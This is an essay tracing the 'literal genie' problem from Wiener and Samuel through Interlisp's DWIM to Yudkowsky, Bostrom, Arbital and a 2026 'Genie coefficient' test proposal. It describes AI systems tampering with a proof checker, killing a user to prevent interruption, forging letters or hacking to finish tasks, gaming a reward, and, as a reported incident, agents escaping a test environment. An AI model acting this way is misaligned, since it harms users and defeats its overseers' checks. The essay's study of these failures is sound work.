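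Wiener also explained the danger in practical terms. People usually get what they want by comparing partial results with what they expected and changing course. They cannot do this if they see no results until the machine has finished. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over if the car headed for a tree.

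### "A machine is not a genie"

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the main passage. Samuel wrote that "a machine is not a genie", that it has no will and does not work by magic, and that only what has been put in comes out, except when it malfunctions. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the same sentence with a phrase that contradicts Wiener by name.

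In 1960, the literal-minded computer and the genie supported opposite sides of an argument. Samuel treated a computer's dependence on its instructions as a reason not to fear it. He wrote that any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer had specified.

This is a good answer to people who fear that machines will develop wills of their own, but it does not answer the war game. A plan that wins on points but loses the country could be such a subsidiary intention, derived by the programmer's rules from the programmer's definition of victory. Wiener's argument depended only on a badly stated purpose and too little time to intervene.

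Samuel kept to his view. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, comments on Wiener that survive in a computer file dated 1981, he wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He also quoted Wiener's calmer view from 1952, that machines threatened people only by embodying "our own stupidities and shortcomings". That view is close to the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out", so Wiener seems to have moved in eight years from something like that saying to the story of the monkey's paw.

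Readers outside science also met these tales in discussions of computers before DWIM existed. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in the business magazine *Fortune*, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster.

### Teitelman's adviser and the three wishes

Marvin Minsky had the closest connection to DWIM of anyone who wrote about genies, because he supervised the thesis in which the name appears. He also disliked the idea behind Samuel's answer, and in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium* he attacked the "widespread superstition" that nobody can write a program without first formulating extremely clearly and precisely what it should do.

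In his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names* (1984), Minsky predicted the end of programming as people knew it. Users would convey what they wanted through words, gestures or examples, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. Such programs would be a far more ambitious DWIM. Minsky thought they brought serious risks, because the more freedom people give a servant to choose its methods, the more likely they are to find out too late that it has misinterpreted their goals. His examples were Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw".

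Minsky also doubted that people have clear wishes for a machine to discover. He thought that human wishes are mixed from the start, even when people believe they know what they want and just can't express it. He suggested that a person offered three wishes by a genie should first ask it what they wanted most. This problem did not arise with DWIM, because a person who types PRTTYPRNT has a particular word in mind.

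Minsky's epilogue does not mention DWIM or Teitelman, although it credits another group at Xerox, Alan Kay's, with developing icons for personal computers. It does not mention Wiener either, though Minsky and Wiener chose some of the same tales. Minsky had the chance to connect DWIM with the genie, but the text does not show that he did.

### The Outcome Pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, gave the literal genie a more mechanical form. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine. The user gives each possible outcome a reset probability, the chance that the device will turn back time if that outcome occurs. The outcomes that survive then have probabilities in proportion to

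ordinary probability × (1 − reset probability)

Suppose the user of a fair coin sets the reset probability to 99 per cent for heads and 1 per cent for tails. Heads survives with a weight of 0.5 × 0.01 and tails with 0.5 × 0.99, so the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

In the story, the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump does not accept English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets farther from the building's centre. He shouts "Get my mother out of the building!", but only for luck. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

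The formula gives a dead mother the same weight as a living one at the same distance, so an explosion that throws her a long way can outweigh a rescue that leaves her on the pavement, even if the rescue was more likely to begin with. The pump has reached the stated goal by unwanted means. A facility like DWIM would not have helped, because the pump accepted the input without an error.

In Yudkowsky's next version, the wish forbids explosions, but the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He prefaces the essay with a wish for immortality from the Open-Source Wish Project, which tried to draft wishes without loopholes. The wish specifies how fast the body must heal and how many days a year it may be ill. Yudkowsky considers such drafting futile because nobody can foresee every route to the goal. "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", he writes.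 Wiener had similarly argued that failsafe devices are of very little value against a danger nobody has recognized.

Yudkowsky's essay mentions neither Wiener nor DWIM. In a 2013 post about Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" on LessWrong, the web forum that hosts many of Yudkowsky's essays, a reader was "struck by the strong overlap" between the paper and the forum's discussions of AI risk. That surprise suggests the ideas were rediscovered, but it is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky had read six years earlier.

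In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay, objecting that people were citing it as proof that he had expected advanced AI to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the essay was about how complicated those values are, and so about what someone would have to get an AI to want. An author's account of his own essay seventeen years later deserves some caution, but the story supports him, because the Outcome Pump has no mind and cannot misunderstand anyone.

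### What the machine was told and what the user meant

In 2013 another LessWrong post, *Using computers to find a cure*, challenged the whole comparison of AI to a genie. It begins with someone typing "cure cancer" into a powerful optimization program, one that searches for the inputs that give the highest score. The computer replies that it has no command `cure` and asks whether the user meant `cube` or `curl`. These spelling suggestions are much like the ones DWIM made. On Interlisp's measure both would score 75, and DWIM would have made no correction because of the tie.

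To make the program useful, the user would have to build a model of human cells and define a score. The post suggests multiplying the fraction of cancer cells that a drug disrupts by the fraction of healthy cells that it leaves alone. A drug that killed every cell would score zero. The program would search only among chemicals in the model, so it could not find other ways to kill the patient.

The author then imagines a machine that can understand the spoken words "cure cancer". To interpret the sound, the machine must infer the thoughts that led the speaker to say the words. Killing everyone would also end cancer, but the speaker was not thinking of that, so the machine would have to do separate and difficult work to find this perverse reading. On this view, a genie that does what it is told but not what the user meant is no easier to build than a helpful one.

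One commenter asked who had claimed that it was easier, and quoted the passage where the Outcome Pump takes no English. Another pointed out that some dangerous goals may not require any understanding of people, such as a formal goal of proving a theorem, with permission to use resources in the outside world. The author replied that a machine with this goal would need an enormous model of the world, and that its easiest course would be to tamper with the program that checks the proof. But tampering would also be an unwanted way to reach the goal, so the second point somewhat supports the commenter.

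The main answer to the post is that a machine can understand a wish perfectly and still not act on that understanding. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI that has the goal of making people happy and achieves it in a way they would hate. The AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", he writes, but its goal is happiness as the programmers coded it. On this argument, the programmers have to set the goal before the machine is clever enough to help them state it, and becoming cleverer later gives the machine no reason to replace that goal.

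One part of a program may be able to work out what the user meant, while the part that carries out the command never uses it. Interlisp's PRETTYPRINT command had a small version of this problem until Teitelman made it call the spelling corrector.

The objection works against a genie that hears a request, tries to obey it, and still settles on a perverse reading. It doesn't apply to the Outcome Pump, or to any system whose designers wrote a bad goal in formal terms. The answer to the objection assumes that the goal comes first and the understanding later. Developers have since trained language models partly by having a model judge its own answers against written principles, so a system's understanding can help shape its goals during training. The answer is therefore less general than it looked in 2013, but such training still doesn't guarantee that the finished system will act on what it understands.

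### Where the name DWIM went

Bostrom's book also discusses the phrase "do what I mean". In *Superintelligence 24*, a session of an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2015) asked whether telling an AI one's hopes for the world and adding "Do what I mean" differed substantially from saying "Do what I want". The difference was large in Teitelman's DWIM, which guessed what users had meant to type and had no information about their hopes. Hackers' dictionaries had been spreading the phrase for three decades, so Bostrom's use of it does not show that he had Interlisp in mind.

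*Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, also uses the abbreviation DWIM. It describes levels of "DWIMness" for an AI that has broad, human-like abilities (an artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and carries out tasks people assign to it. At the lowest level, the AI does not know that someone who asks for a cancer cure wants the patient to live, so people must check all its plans for side effects. At higher levels, it knows roughly what people dislike, then what they expect to happen, and then what they want. Near the top, it can tell when new information would change a user's mind. At the highest level, it does what people would have asked for if they were as intelligent as it is.

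The article warns of a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", where the AI is right so often that users stop checking its plans. A method that works 99 per cent of the time falls far short of the article's standard of one failure in a hundred million. DWIM's users had already gone for coffee while it corrected their programs, and RdMail's users had pressed return out of habit. Arbital uses the programmers' name but doesn't mention these experiences.

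Herd's *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* extends DWIM to DWIMAC, "do what I mean and check". Herd proposes building an AI whose central goal is to follow its principal's instructions as the principal intended them. It would need to learn only what people tend to mean by what they say, not human values in general. He compares it to a good employee who repeats an assignment back before starting, and who doesn't cancel the boss's appointments just because the boss said he needed rest.

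Unlike Interlisp's CAUTIOUS mode, Herd's employee would not take silence as approval. Herd thinks current language models understand what people mean more than 90 per cent of the time, which might be adequate if people question the AI diligently and shut it down when its answers are bad. Arbital described even 99 per cent as dangerous, so a lot depends on the checking. Herd also admits that an AI might take its goal to an extreme, for example by killing the user after the first instruction so that nobody could interrupt it. He does not trace DWIMAC to Teitelman.

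The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell provides the one documented link to a working DWIM. In her 2022 *Quanta Magazine* column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she recalls learning to program on a Symbolics Lisp Machine, a computer built to run Lisp. After an error she could type "DWIM", and the machine would try to work out what she had meant, which it did surprisingly often. Mitchell calls the command "a microcosm of the more modern problem of 'AI alignment'".

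Mitchell's experience clearly influenced how she explains alignment, but it is not evidence that DWIM influenced alignment researchers. Her next examples also fit the comparison poorly. In one, a programmer trained a robot vacuum cleaner by rewarding speed and penalizing collisions with the front bumper, and the robot learned to drive backwards. No command had failed, so the programmer would have had no error to correct by typing "DWIM". Mitchell also doubts the genie picture's premise that a machine could surpass people at every mental task and still lack ordinary common sense.

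### The Genie coefficient

In July 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed a way to measure how often AI agents behave like genies. Their *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* defines the coefficient as the gap between what a user asked for, as a reasonable person would understand it, and what the AI did. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality.

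Schneier and Raghavan describe two kinds of failure. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, satisfies the literal request with a result nobody wanted, such as a coffee plantation for someone who asked for coffee. A "golem" genie delivers the right result by harmful means, such as hacking an airline to book a seat. The line between the two is not always clear. If an agent seeks a refund for a toaster by sending a legal threat on fake letterhead, they count it as a Dionysus failure, although the user wanted the refund and would object to the forgery. They accept that one botched task can involve both kinds of failure.

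The measure excludes ordinary mistakes, such as an agent supplying second-quarter figures when the user asked for the third quarter's. It also excludes cases where an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving.

The tests would put agents in a closed-off copy of a real system, with tools they could misuse and tempting shortcuts that a reasonable person would reject. Some tasks would have no honest solution. Testers could also give the same request in settings where the reasonable response differs. They would score the two failures separately and together, weight each by the harm it would do, and judge an agent by its worst behaviour. They would also run the same model in different harnesses, the software that controls which tools a model can use and how freely it can act. An agent could not earn a good score by refusing tasks or asking too many questions.

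That last rule deals with a problem that RdMail's designers knew well, since their users had demanded a way to turn off confirmations. The proposal's bigger advance is to cover valid requests, which DWIM and RdMail could not check. It is still a plan, with no formula or results. Schneier and Raghavan draw on Midas, the golem and the sorcerer's apprentice. They also quote a joke from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told there is some in the cells of the eggplant. They do not mention DWIM, so their sources are folklore and older thinking about language and computers.

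Two readers of Schneier's blog raised good objections. One doubted that testers could keep the agents contained. That same week, OpenAI had admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other reader disagreed with the suggestion that a user should be responsible only for the plain intent of a request, and that anything beyond its reasonable meaning is the AI's misbehaviour. He argued that a company that builds a bridge from steel it knows to be unreliable cannot excuse itself by saying it never meant the bridge to fall.
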